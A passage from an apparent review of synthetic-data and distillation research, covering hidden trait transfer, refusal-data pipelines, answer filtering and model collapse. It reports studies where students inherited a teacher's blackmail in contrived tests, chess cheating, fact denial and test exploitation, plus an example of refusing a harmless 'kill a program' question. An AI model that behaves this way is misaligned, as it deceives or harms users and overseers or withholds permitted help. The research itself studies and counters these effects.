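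There is better evidence that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The system prompt during training said that the student was ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. With no system prompt, 13.0% did, compared with 8.9% before training, and with Qwen's default prompt, 0.9% did. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans.

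More complex traits can transfer in other setups. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used teachers whose traits came from fine-tuning or steering instead of a prompt.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Comparison | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% before training | 59.8% |
| Answering in French when the prompt has a female name | number lists | 0.0% with male names | 23.5% |
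| Trying to cheat at chess | number lists | 10.9% before training | 58.3% |

The letter-counting result is the closest to ordinary instruction tuning, because the data was normal text and the student copied sampled words. A second student trained on the untuned model's answers to the same prompts showed no gain, so ordinary practice at answering instructions doesn't explain the improvement. A single steering vector reached only 48.8% on this task, which suggests Blank and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. In the chess experiment, the student had more information because it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position.

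### What this means for content filters

A filter that checks one record at a time can't detect a teacher model's preference for cats in a list of numbers the model generated. A stricter judge or a longer list of banned words wouldn't help. When the teacher and student share a base model, a developer therefore needs to know which model generated the data and how it behaves on other tasks.

Such pairs are common. A company that trains specialists from one base model and combines them through distillation meets the condition, and DeepSeek's method also passes on the specialists' probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on probabilities strengthened the transfer in several experiments, but they used responses written by the teacher. Feng and colleagues regard on-policy self-distillation, where the student writes the responses, as an open question. If a specialist learned to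 exploit its tests during reinforcement learning, filtering its answers may not keep this habit out of the final model.

Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of synthetic data consider how developers will use it, since the same data can transfer a trait in one training setup but not in another. Their results also suggest that developers could test a dataset with little compute by training a low-rank student on a sample and looking for changes in behaviour, since low-rank students were the most sensitive to hidden preferences.

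Subliminal learning is much less of a concern when the teacher and student come from different families. The K2-Horizon models started from the team's own base models, so text from Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash is unlikely to pass hidden traits to them in this way. Filtering the visible content may still not be enough, because traits can also pass between families through ordinary answers.

### Traits that cross between families

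Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes two unwanted behaviours in Gemini 3 Flash. The model doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. To find the source of these behaviours, the researchers fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, paired with different sets of answers. Both behaviours appeared with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

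Removing the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the student's doubts about the year, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's made the doubts disappear. Likewise, removing 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play had almost no effect on blackmail, but replacing the answers eliminated it. With the prompts gone, the student had no example of the right behaviour and apparently inferred how to behave from Gemini's other answers.

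Google DeepMind argues that this isn't subliminal learning, since Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights, but the two are still related models from one company. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, ran a stronger test with models from different companies. Training a Nemotron model on 20,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4 raised its rate of attempted blackmail from 4.7% of tests to about 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing Gemma's answers to them with another model's cut it to 8.7%. Blackmail did not transfer to a Qwen base model, so a teacher's traits don't always reach the student.

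In another of Conmy's experiments, a Qwen model that often denied documented facts about Chinese politics taught a small Llama model. A filter found and removed only four China-related examples among the 20,000. The student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for the untrained Llama model. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the student's rate to roughly 5%. The untrained model is a weak comparison, since a small model that has just learned to answer confidently may deny true statements by mistake. The student given the honest answers is a better comparison because the rest of its training was the same.

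An identity check like the one in process_entry stops the student from claiming to be its teacher, but doesn't remove the teacher's other habits. Conmy trained a Qwen model on answers from Gemma 3, which tends to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Deleting every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from calling itself Gemma, but the student still expressed just as much distress.

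The cause of these transfers is still uncertain, but subtle content seems more likely than a hidden code. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a preference for a country or religion is passed on even after a judge model told what to look for has filtered the data. The effect also occurs between different models. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the data, and people and judge models could often identify it by reading the data closely. Conmy reports early follow-up work suggesting that general political content, which his filter didn't target, may explain the denials about China.

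Replacing a teacher's answers on the relevant subject is the best-supported remedy so far. Nous Research trained Qwen3.8-27B further with the open-weight model Inkling as the teacher, and the share of answers adopting the Chinese state's account fell from 22% to 0.9%. The company wrote both the training data and the test, though it removed training prompts that overlapped with the test.

### How safety and refusal examples are made

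Developers want the student to copy some of the teacher's habits, such as refusing dangerous requests. *Nemotron 3 Nano* started with unsafe prompts from four public datasets, two on harmful content and two on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. It added safe prompts from one of those datasets so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

The next step was to wrap each unsafe prompt in instructions, tailored to its subject, that lead the teacher to a suitable reply. For a message about self-harm, for example, the instructions encourage the teacher to mention a suicide-prevention helpline instead of giving a flat refusal. A classifier trained to recognise unsafe content then filtered the replies.

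This classifier can reject a reply that explains how to make a weapon, but it won't necessarily catch an unhelpful one. If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program and the teacher refuses because the question mentions killing, the refusal passes because it contains nothing unsafe. Catching this requires a separate check on whether the teacher answered the safe prompts. NVIDIA presumably removes the wrapper before training, since real users won't supply one, so a reply that begins "As instructed, I will suggest a helpline" would refer to an instruction missing from the student's training example.

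Other developers reuse these examples. About 1% of the *K2-Horizon* team's collection from public sources, or 175,491 records, came from two NVIDIA safety datasets. Each record had to pass process_entry, which checks that a refusal is well formed but not that refusing was right. Details that were correct in the original may be wrong in later versions. NVIDIA translated safety examples into six languages for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and a translated reply could still give an American helpline number to a reader in Japan.

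Safety examples are a small part of most mixtures, but they can affect behaviour beyond refusals. In one Google DeepMind experiment, researchers trained a student on 10,000 prompts, using Gemini's answers for 89 of them and Olmo's for the rest. The 89 prompts all came from a public safety dataset, and Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused each one. The student's rate of blackmail rose. The finding is preliminary, because the results were noisy and almost every change of this kind affected blackmail to some degree. It still suggests that developers should test a new set of refusals on behaviours other than refusing.

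## Whether filtering out wrong answers improves the trained model

Controlled experiments give less support than one might expect to the idea that removing wrong answers from training data makes the student model more accurate. The reasoning behind the idea is that SFT trains the student to reproduce the responses in its data, so wrong answers should teach it errors.

One reason is that a mistake usually takes up a small part of its record. Suppose a trace for the train question correctly counts two hours from 14:50 to 16:50 and then adds 25 minutes instead of 15. The answer is wrong, but most of the trace breaks up the problem correctly. Because the loss weights every token equally, the student trains mostly on the correct part.

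Filtering out wrong answers shrinks the dataset and, like any rejection sampling, skews it towards easy problems, even when the filter is perfect. Filtering helps only if the benefit of removing the errors outweighs these effects.

### Training on nothing but wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested the argument directly. They had Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. The math-verify checker accepted 22,222 solutions and rejected 25,778. They then trained one copy of each student model on the accepted solutions and another on the rejected ones.

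On five mathematics benchmarks, the student models trained on rejected solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on accepted ones. This figure overstates the benefit of the rejected solutions, because the students could already solve some of the problems before training. The rejected solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that the accepted ones did.

The table shows average scores, in per cent, on three other benchmarks covering general knowledge, science and coding. All these models were trained with the standard SFT loss.

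| Student | Before training | Trained on accepted solutions | Trained on rejected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The teacher failed more often on hard problems, so the rejected set contains more of them, which could have offset some of the harm from wrong answers. But problem difficulty seems to matter little in this setting. When Yu and colleagues trained two larger models only on problems that those models already solved at least seven times in eight, the gains were close to those from a random set of 3,000 problems. Some rejected solutions were probably correct too, since answer checkers often mark correct answers wrong because of their notation.

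They conclude that students mainly learn behaviours from long reasoning traces, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a derivation going, and learn much less from the particular facts. Scores on the training problems support this. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of them before training, 36.4% after training on accepted solutions and 34.6% after training on rejected ones. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. It may not have memorised them because wrong solutions to the same problem often disagree, so no single wrong answer appears often enough for the model to learn it. If so, a teacher that makes the same mistake every time would do more harm.

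The experiment also tested whether the standard loss makes errors especially easy to learn. If the student gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the standard loss is

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p)$$

The standard loss therefore raises the probability of unlikely tokens, including mistakes the student wouldn't have made, much more strongly than an alternative loss of $-p$ does. Yet rejected solutions did no more damage with the standard loss than with the alternative. With the standard loss, the two Qwen3 students in the table scored 0.4 and 1.6 points higher after training on rejected solutions than on accepted ones, but with the alternative loss they scored 0.9 and 1.0 points lower.

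Other studies have also found wrong traces useful, but not always as useful as correct ones. In *Stepwise-Querying*, students trained on all the teachers' solutions did better than students trained only on those with correct answers. The paper cites a 2025 finding that shuffling or deleting the steps of a trace does more harm than a wrong final answer. It also cites Lippmann and Yang (2025), who found that training on traces with wrong answers improved the base model, but training on the correct versions improved it more.

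Wrong solutions are most useful when correct ones are scarce. With only 512 correct solutions, Yu and colleagues' smallest student averaged 20.4% on the mathematics benchmarks. Adding five wrong solutions for each correct one raised the average to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. The larger set also meant six times as much training, so the gain may come from quantity alone, but it still matters to a developer who would otherwise discard the wrong solutions.

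### The OpenThoughts3 experiments

To develop the OpenThoughts3 dataset, Guha, Marten and colleagues (*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, 2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments, testing one step of the pipeline at a time. In each experiment, they produced 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and scored the resulting model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. They kept the best option for each step when testing the next.

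To test answer filters, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 from the answers that passed. One control was a random sample of 31,600 unfiltered answers, and another was all 63,200. The table gives the results for mathematics data, in per cent.

| Answers kept | Average of eight benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
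| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| English only | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Verified by a GPT model | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Without long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 |

No filter beat random selection. On the mathematics benchmarks, models trained on verified answers scored 3.4 points lower than models trained on randomly chosen ones, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Because several filters were tested, this is suggestive but not strong evidence of harm.

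Verification may have removed hard problems from the student's training data. In an earlier step, Guha and colleagues gained four to six points over random selection by choosing the questions that a model rated hardest or gave the longest answers to. A correctness filter tends to favor easier questions, as Meta's developers found with Llama 3.

The best filter for coding data was a small classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from those of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. The best filter for science data kept the longest answers. Neither filter tests correctness, and neither clearly beat keeping every answer, so the final pipeline does not filter answers.

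These results don't rule out a benefit from a perfect filter. The GPT model that verified the mathematics answers presumably made mistakes, and DeepSeek-R1 may have written too few wrong answers for their removal to matter. Training on the full set instead of a random half added only 0.3 points, so the effect of a small change in data quality would have been hard to see.

Another experiment weakens the objection that filtering leaves too few questions. The team compared one, four and 16 answers per question while keeping the size of the dataset fixed. Sixteen answers to each of roughly 2,000 questions worked about as well as single answers to many more questions. On science data without exact duplicates, the averages were 36.2% and 35.0%, respectively, with standard errors of about half a point. Yu and colleagues tested a wider range and found that 500 problems attempted 128 times each gave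 almost the same scores as 16,000 problems attempted four times each. A developer who loses data to a filter can therefore replace most of it by using the teacher model to generate more answers to the remaining questions, though this takes more computing.

The choice of teacher mattered far more than any answer filter. The table shows the student's average over the eight benchmarks, in per cent.

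| Teacher | Student trained on coding data | Student trained on mathematics data |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 was not the better teacher, even though it outscored QwQ-32B on several of the benchmarks, including by 23 points on a set of engineering entrance problems. This suggests that correct answers were not what mattered most.

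### Filtering the attempts of agents

An agent's attempt at a task is a sequence of actions, called a trajectory, so a failed attempt may contain many bad decisions as well as a wrong result. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied the OpenThoughts method to trajectories. They trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 10,000 trajectories, mostly from the open-weight model GLM-4.7, and tested it on three benchmarks of software and terminal work.

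Dropping trajectories with fewer than five turns from the training data gave an average score of 19.9%, compared with 18.4% for dropping those that ran out of time and 17.1% for dropping those of subagents. Longer trajectories also contain more text, so a second test of the five-turn minimum used about 145 million tokens on each side. Training on the 9,859 longer trajectories gave a score of 18.0%, compared with 14.5% for 14,470 trajectories chosen at random.

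None of these filters checks whether the agent completed its task. The team also reports filtering the final dataset of 100,000 trajectories only by number of turns. Qwen3-32B trained on this data averaged 44.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the next best model with open data. A developer can therefore train a good agent without a correctness filter, but the experiment doesn't show whether adding one would have made the agent better.

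Keeping only successful trajectories could partly undo the benefit of longer ones, because failed trajectories in Together AI's coding dataset were longer than successful ones. A success filter doesn't have to conflict with a minimum of five turns, which removes only the shortest trajectories, some of which probably come from agents that gave up early.

The comparison of teachers is further evidence that a trajectory's value for training depends on more than whether it completes the task. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of five models on the benchmarks and presumably completed the most tasks, but its student averaged only 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for GLM-4.7's student. One possible reason is that GPT-5.3-Codex's trajectories lacked the reasoning behind each action, which providers of closed models often withhold.

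Two other projects found that filtering by outcome helps agents. The older one, *AgentTuning* (2023), used GPT-4 as a teacher on tasks that it often failed. The developers kept only fully successful trajectories, except on one difficult set of web tasks, where they accepted a reward of two-thirds. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining 1,866 trajectories scored 1.96 on the kinds of task in the training data and 0.65 on new kinds. A model trained on the unfiltered trajectories scored 1.34 and 0.47. This is the clearest harm from unfiltered data in any of these experiments, even though the unfiltered set was larger.

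The other, *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), trained agents to do machine-learning research, where an attempt can succeed to different degrees. The developers varied how well a trajectory had to perform to be included in the training data. A lower threshold gave them more data, but they found a smaller, cleaner set "vastly preferable". Complete trajectories also worked better than a larger set in which software had cut off the long ones, about 35% of the total. Truncation can damage a trajectory even when every action in it is sensible, because the student model isn't shown how the work ends.

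### K2-Horizon's unverified data

*K2-Horizon* is the largest public effort to train on mostly unfiltered data. The team calls its principle "Behaviors before correctness" and thinks unverified trajectories still teach a model to explore a repository, plan and recover from errors. The team filtered only occasionally for correctness during mid-training and most of SFT, then trained on correct trajectories in the final phase.

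During that final phase, the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, to 10% of its peak. The phase lasted 50 billion tokens for every model that had SFT. The unfiltered phase before it lasted 280 billion tokens for the largest model, 220 billion for the models with 32 and 36 billion parameters, and 200 billion for those with 3.7 and 7 billion.

The team still tried to make the earlier data correct. Besides adjusting the difficulty of its pull-request tasks, it gave the agent more detailed working instructions and stricter requirements to check its own work when a task came with few hints. This reduces errors without requiring a test for each of 2.3 million attempts.

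The report says this approach helps but doesn't isolate its effect by comparing it with an alternative. The model did improve over post-training as a whole, from 37.8% to 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a live terminal. At the end of mid-training, 12.9% of attempts contained a run of at least five turns in which the agent kept trying to interrupt or kill a program. RL hadn't made these runs less frequent, but they disappeared during SFT. This is consistent with the idea that unfiltered data can teach good behaviour. But SFT also introduced new teachers and new tasks, and ended with training on the correct trajectories, so any of these could be the cause.

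Even a gain during the last phase alone wouldn't show that correctness mattered, because lowering the learning rate usually improves a model by itself. A fair test would run that phase twice from the same checkpoint, once on correct trajectories and once on a random sample of the same size. The team has released its intermediate checkpoints and data pipelines, so outsiders could run this test on one of the smaller models.

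*ZGCM-1* (2026), another fully open model, shows that scale doesn't force the choice of whether to filter. Its developers filtered software trajectories during mid-training. Where they could run the code, they scored each trajectory on the results, the feedback in its last turn and its number of turns. Where they couldn't, they looked for evidence in the edits, commands and logs instead of relying on the agent's claim that its code worked. The two projects differ in too many other ways for their benchmark scores to show which policy is better.

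### Why a stricter filter can make a model worse

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study the trade-off in linear regression, a model simple enough to analyse exactly. For example, a formula might predict house prices from $d$ features, with weights estimated from $n$ real sales. The formula then prices $m$ more houses, and each price includes random noise of typical size $\tilde\sigma$, much as sampling adds randomness to a language model's answers. A verifier that knows each house's true price accepts any prediction within $\delta$ of it. The last step fits new weights to the accepted examples.

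Suppose the first formula gives gardens too much weight. Its prices for houses with large gardens are too high on average, but the noise brings a few of them close to the true price, and the verifier accepts those. Fitting new weights to the accepted prices reduces the error. Without the verifier, the new formula would have the same error as the old one.

A stricter threshold makes the accepted prices more accurate but leaves fewer of them. It can also change which houses remain. The formula was already nearly right about houses without gardens, so their prices pass easily, but they contain no information about what a garden is worth.

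The effect on the new formula depends on how many weights the last step updates. Call this number $s$, so that $d-s$ weights stay frozen. When the noise is larger than both the threshold and the first formula's typical error, the main result simplifies, up to constant factors, to

$$\text{excess risk} \approx \frac{s}{n}\left[\left(\frac{d-s}{n\tilde\sigma^2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\delta}{\tilde\sigma}\right)^4\right] + \frac{s\,\delta\,\tilde\sigma}{m} + \frac{s\,(d-s)\,\tilde\sigma}{n\,m\,\delta}$$

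Excess risk is the error that better values of the updated weights could remove. Halving $\delta$ divides the fourth-power term by 16 and halves the next one, but doubles the last. If every weight is updated, $d-s$ is zero and the last term disappears, so a stricter threshold keeps helping as long as enough examples remain. If some weights are frozen, their errors act as extra noise in the accepted examples, and the fit needs many examples to average it out. Tightening the threshold then lowers the risk at first and later raises it.

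The analysis also shows why the generated answers need variety. If the noise is small compared with the formula's own error, the verifier mostly accepts houses that the formula already priced well, and the new weights are only slightly better. Similarly, if a language model generated nearly identical answers to each question, the correct ones kept for training would mostly come from questions it could already answer.

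The lesson probably applies to language models too, so a developer should check how many examples remain after filtering and which tasks they cover, as well as how accurate they are. The formula can't set a threshold for a language model because it assumes a perfect verifier, normally distributed inputs and errors that vary in size, whereas many checks on a language model's answers give only a pass or a fail. Freezing some of a formula's weights is also only loosely like training a small part of a neural network.

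A more important difference is that the formula generates its own training data, so the verifier is its only source of new information. In most distillation, the data comes from a teacher that can do things the student can't. A wrong price in the regression is also just a number, whereas a wrong solution can be long and sound apart from one step. The theory therefore doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues' results, but it can't explain them.

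### Testing data by training on it

Neither theory nor a dataset's accuracy reliably predicts how the dataset will affect the trained model, so some developers train a trial model on a sample before the full run. The *Micius-Flash* developers do this after checking individual examples. They do a small supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run with fixed settings, evaluate the resulting model separately, and break down the scores by subject, concept and difficulty.

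They then trace each failure to the part of their subject map it came from. If the data barely covers a concept, they collect more sources on it. If the model knows two concepts but can't combine them, they generate more questions that need both. If the questions are ambiguous or the answers wrong, they correct the data. Checking examples one at a time can find ambiguous questions and wrong answers but not the first two problems, because every example can be correct while a whole subject is missing. The report gives no scores for models trained with and without this loop, so it doesn't show whether the loop improves the model.

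To measure a filter's effect, a developer also has to train on an alternative set, which takes considerable computing power. In Raoof and colleagues' project, each run on 10,000 trajectories used 160 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's GH200 chips. The team's benchmark of 100 software tasks is also, on its own, too imprecise to reliably detect a one-point gain from a filter. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the scores from two datasets have to differ by roughly 4.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

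Results from small trials also may not hold in large runs. Raoof and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the tasks gave no reliable improvement at 10,000 examples. When they scaled up from 31,600 to 100,000 examples, adding more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping, but scores rose by 7.7 points on the software tasks and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a set that included rewritten versions of one small source. The same could be true of filtering, since wrong answers that do no harm in a small dataset might limit improvement in a large one, but these experiments don't test that.

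### When filtering is likely to help

The type of task matters because it determines how much of a training example a mistake spoils. The best evidence for keeping wrong answers comes from long solutions to mathematics problems, although Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with science questions. We can infer little from it about short factual answers. If someone asks for the capital of Tanzania and the response is "Dar es Salaam", the student model can learn only the error, because the response contains no sound reasoning. Agent tasks lie in between. A failed attempt may consist of one late slip after good work or of fifty aimless commands, which may be why the results for agents are mixed.

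Training on a teacher's failed attempts helps only if they contain skills that the student lacks. The teacher doesn't have to be very strong. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B failed more than half of its attempts, but it had been through post-training and most of its students hadn't. A model can learn little from its own unfiltered output, so any improvement has to come from the filtering. Lee and Liang's coding results fit this. Training a model on its own solutions lowered its scores when the solutions were unfiltered and raised them when they were filtered.

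The amount of data is a weaker guide to whether filtering helps. Training on wrong solutions helped when Yu and colleagues had only 512 correct ones, but *AgentTuning* got better results without the bad trajectories even though it had fewer than 2,000 good ones. Where correct answers were plentiful, as for OpenThoughts3, removing the wrong ones made no clear difference, so the choice may depend on what the filter costs to run.

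Reinforcement learning after SFT should make filtering less important, because it rewards only the attempts that pass a check. SFT then mainly has to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. Raoof and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.7% before training, 15.1% after SFT and 21.7% after RL, while RL without SFT reached only 3.6%. The largest K2-Horizon model had RL before SFT, and the two mid-size models had none, so only the final phase on correct trajectories could correct any errors they had learned from the unfiltered data. Yu and colleagues and Guha and colleagues measured their student models straight after SFT, so it is unknown whether RL would change their results.

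## Whether repeated training on model output degrades models

Many teacher models learned from the output of earlier models, so mistakes and omissions could build up from one generation to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, the models lose the rare outcomes of the original distribution. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

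Model collapse builds up over generations of training, and it can happen even when each dataset is a fair sample of the output of the model that generated it. It differs from an ordinary lack of variety, which can arise in a single step, such as when a teacher model keeps generating tasks about elastic tensors. A developer can fix that with better prompts.

Researchers define "model collapse" in different ways. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, but another disagreed because it had stopped rising.

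### How rare outcomes disappear

Suppose a model solves the train question by counting forward 90% of the time, by converting the times to minutes 9% of the time, and by using decimal hours 1% of the time. A developer samples 100 answers, and the next model uses each method exactly as often as it appears in the sample. The chance that a sample of $M$ answers misses a method with probability $q$ is

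$$(1-q)^M$$

The chance that the sample contains no examples of a method is 37% for decimal hours and less than one in 10,000 for minutes. If the sample contains no decimal hours, the next model never uses them, so later samples won't contain them either. The chance that decimal hours have disappeared is 53% after two generations and about 84% after ten.

This process does not favour the common methods. If the developer repeated the experiment many times, the average share of decimal hours would stay at 1%, but most runs would have none and a few would have a lot. Eventually only one method remains in each run. Shumailov and colleagues show that each method's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

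Complete collapse is much slower than the loss of rare methods. The chance that two answers use different methods falls by an average of $1/M$ per generation, or 1% here, so it takes about 69 generations to halve. A sample of 10,000 answers would preserve decimal hours for a long time, but a method used once in 10,000 answers would be as likely to disappear as decimal hours were with the smaller sample.

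Real language models don't copy frequencies exactly, because limited capacity and imperfect training add errors. These errors can give probability to answers that the original data never contained. A series of models, each trained on the previous one's output, can therefore lose rare correct answers while gaining new mistakes.

### The argument for collapse

The argument of Shumailov and colleagues rests on three premises:

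1. Each generation trains on the output of the one before.
2. That output replaces the original data.
3. Nothing outside the loop selects which outputs to keep.

Sampling from a model misses some rare outcomes, so the next model trained on those samples does not learn them. Later models cannot recover these outcomes if the original data is no longer used, and mistakes remain if nothing outside the model filters its output. For a normal distribution that each generation re-estimates from a fixed number of samples, the researchers prove that the variance shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the estimated mean drifts, so the theorem describes two separate failures, the loss of variance and the drift of the mean.

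The main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token passage in the training set, and trained the next model on the continuations. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 34 on real text for the first model and rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

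When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor. However, these models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original text may not explain all of the difference. The generation method probably worsened the degradation in both runs, because it searched for highly likely continuations and so left out unusual text more often than plain sampling would.

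### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reject the premise that new data replaces old. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it to train the next model. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed the same or fell when it accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset even when it is synthetic.

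Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. With $d$ inputs, $T$ examples per generation and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected errors of the $n$th model are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

When each new batch replaces the earlier data, every generation adds the full noise of its new batch. If the data accumulates instead, the $i$th batch is only $1/i$ of the data when it is added, so its effect on the squared error is scaled by $1/i^2$. Over any number of generations, these factors sum to no more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

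Accumulation also gives later models more data. To separate this effect from that of keeping earlier data, the researchers tried a third arrangement in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the dataset grows as fast as it would with accumulation. The table shows the errors that the theory predicts, relative to a first model trained on real data.

| Training data | 10th model | 100th model |
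|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only, fixed size | 10 | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data only, growing size | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all synthetic data so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

More synthetic data therefore slows the growth of the error, but only the retained data stops it. Even then, the tenth model is worse than the first. In this theory, accumulation prevents collapse, but synthetic data never improves the model, so a developer would do best to stop after the first generation. The same researchers' image models also got slightly worse with accumulation, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

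Claims about how much synthetic data is safe depend on the definition of collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models kept their performance through one to three rounds of training on data that was 10% to 20% synthetic. Both can be right if collapse means any measurable harm over many rounds in the first paper and a clear loss after a few rounds in the second.

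### Selecting what the next model learns

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reject the premise that synthetic data is used without selection. They trained a small model to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, which software can compute correctly. The model's ordinary answers were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. Among 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%, so the model's own ratings were a poor way to pick out the good answers.

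New models trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the model that generated them, even though that model had trained on only 200,000 examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. For a task with two possible labels and unlimited data, the researchers derive the highest error rate in the synthetic labels that the verifier can overcome. If it accepts correct labels at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, this limit is

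$$e^* = \frac{t}{t+f}$$

The limit is the generator error rate at which half of the accepted labels are correct. Below it, the new model becomes perfectly accurate, and above it, the model learns the opposite of every label. With a verifier that accepts 95% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones ($t=0.95$, $f=0.05$), the limit is 95%. The change is unlikely to be so sharp in real tasks, which have more than two answers and limited data.

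In a second experiment, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a news summarisation dataset, then had it summarise every article in the dataset. Training on the eighth of these summaries closest to the human-written ones produced a better model than training on the full set of human summaries. Selecting summaries with Llama-3, a better summariser, worked about as well as selecting them at random. Selecting them with the Llama-2 model that wrote them worked better, and the resulting model outperformed the one that made the selection. The researchers attribute this improvement to new information from the additional articles.

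These experiments cover only one round of training on synthetic data, so they don't show that selection works indefinitely. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes, citing other work, that a biased verifier can even speed up the loss of variety. Suppose an answer checker rejects half of the train solutions that use minutes because it doesn't recognise "135 minutes". The share of solutions using minutes would fall from 9% to about 0.3% in five generations, even with unlimited samples.

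### When synthetic data adds information

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, offer a general condition that covers both replies. Let $X$ be the truth about a task and $Z_t$ the model at generation $t$. The mutual information $I(X;Z_t)$ measures how much the model reveals about the truth. If each model depends only on its predecessor and on chance, then

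$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$$

because processing a model's output can't create information about something outside it. If a signal $S$ from outside, such as a test suite, a fixed judge or new human data, also influences training, the limit rises to

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

The extra term is the information about the task that is in the signal but not already in the model. Synthetic data can add to the model's information only when this term is positive.

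The training signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts and had it work out its own grading criteria. The judge became stricter every round until it rejected nearly all the responses, although the responses themselves never changed.

The condition is less restrictive than it looks, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use well. Lee and Liang trained Qwen3 models on the models' own filtered answers, and scores rose without any outside check on those answers. The questions came from outside, but the gain may largely reflect better use of information the models already contained. The inequality limits how long such gains can continue but doesn't rule them out. It gives only an upper limit, so a useful signal doesn't guarantee improvement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't predict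 how much data a pipeline needs.

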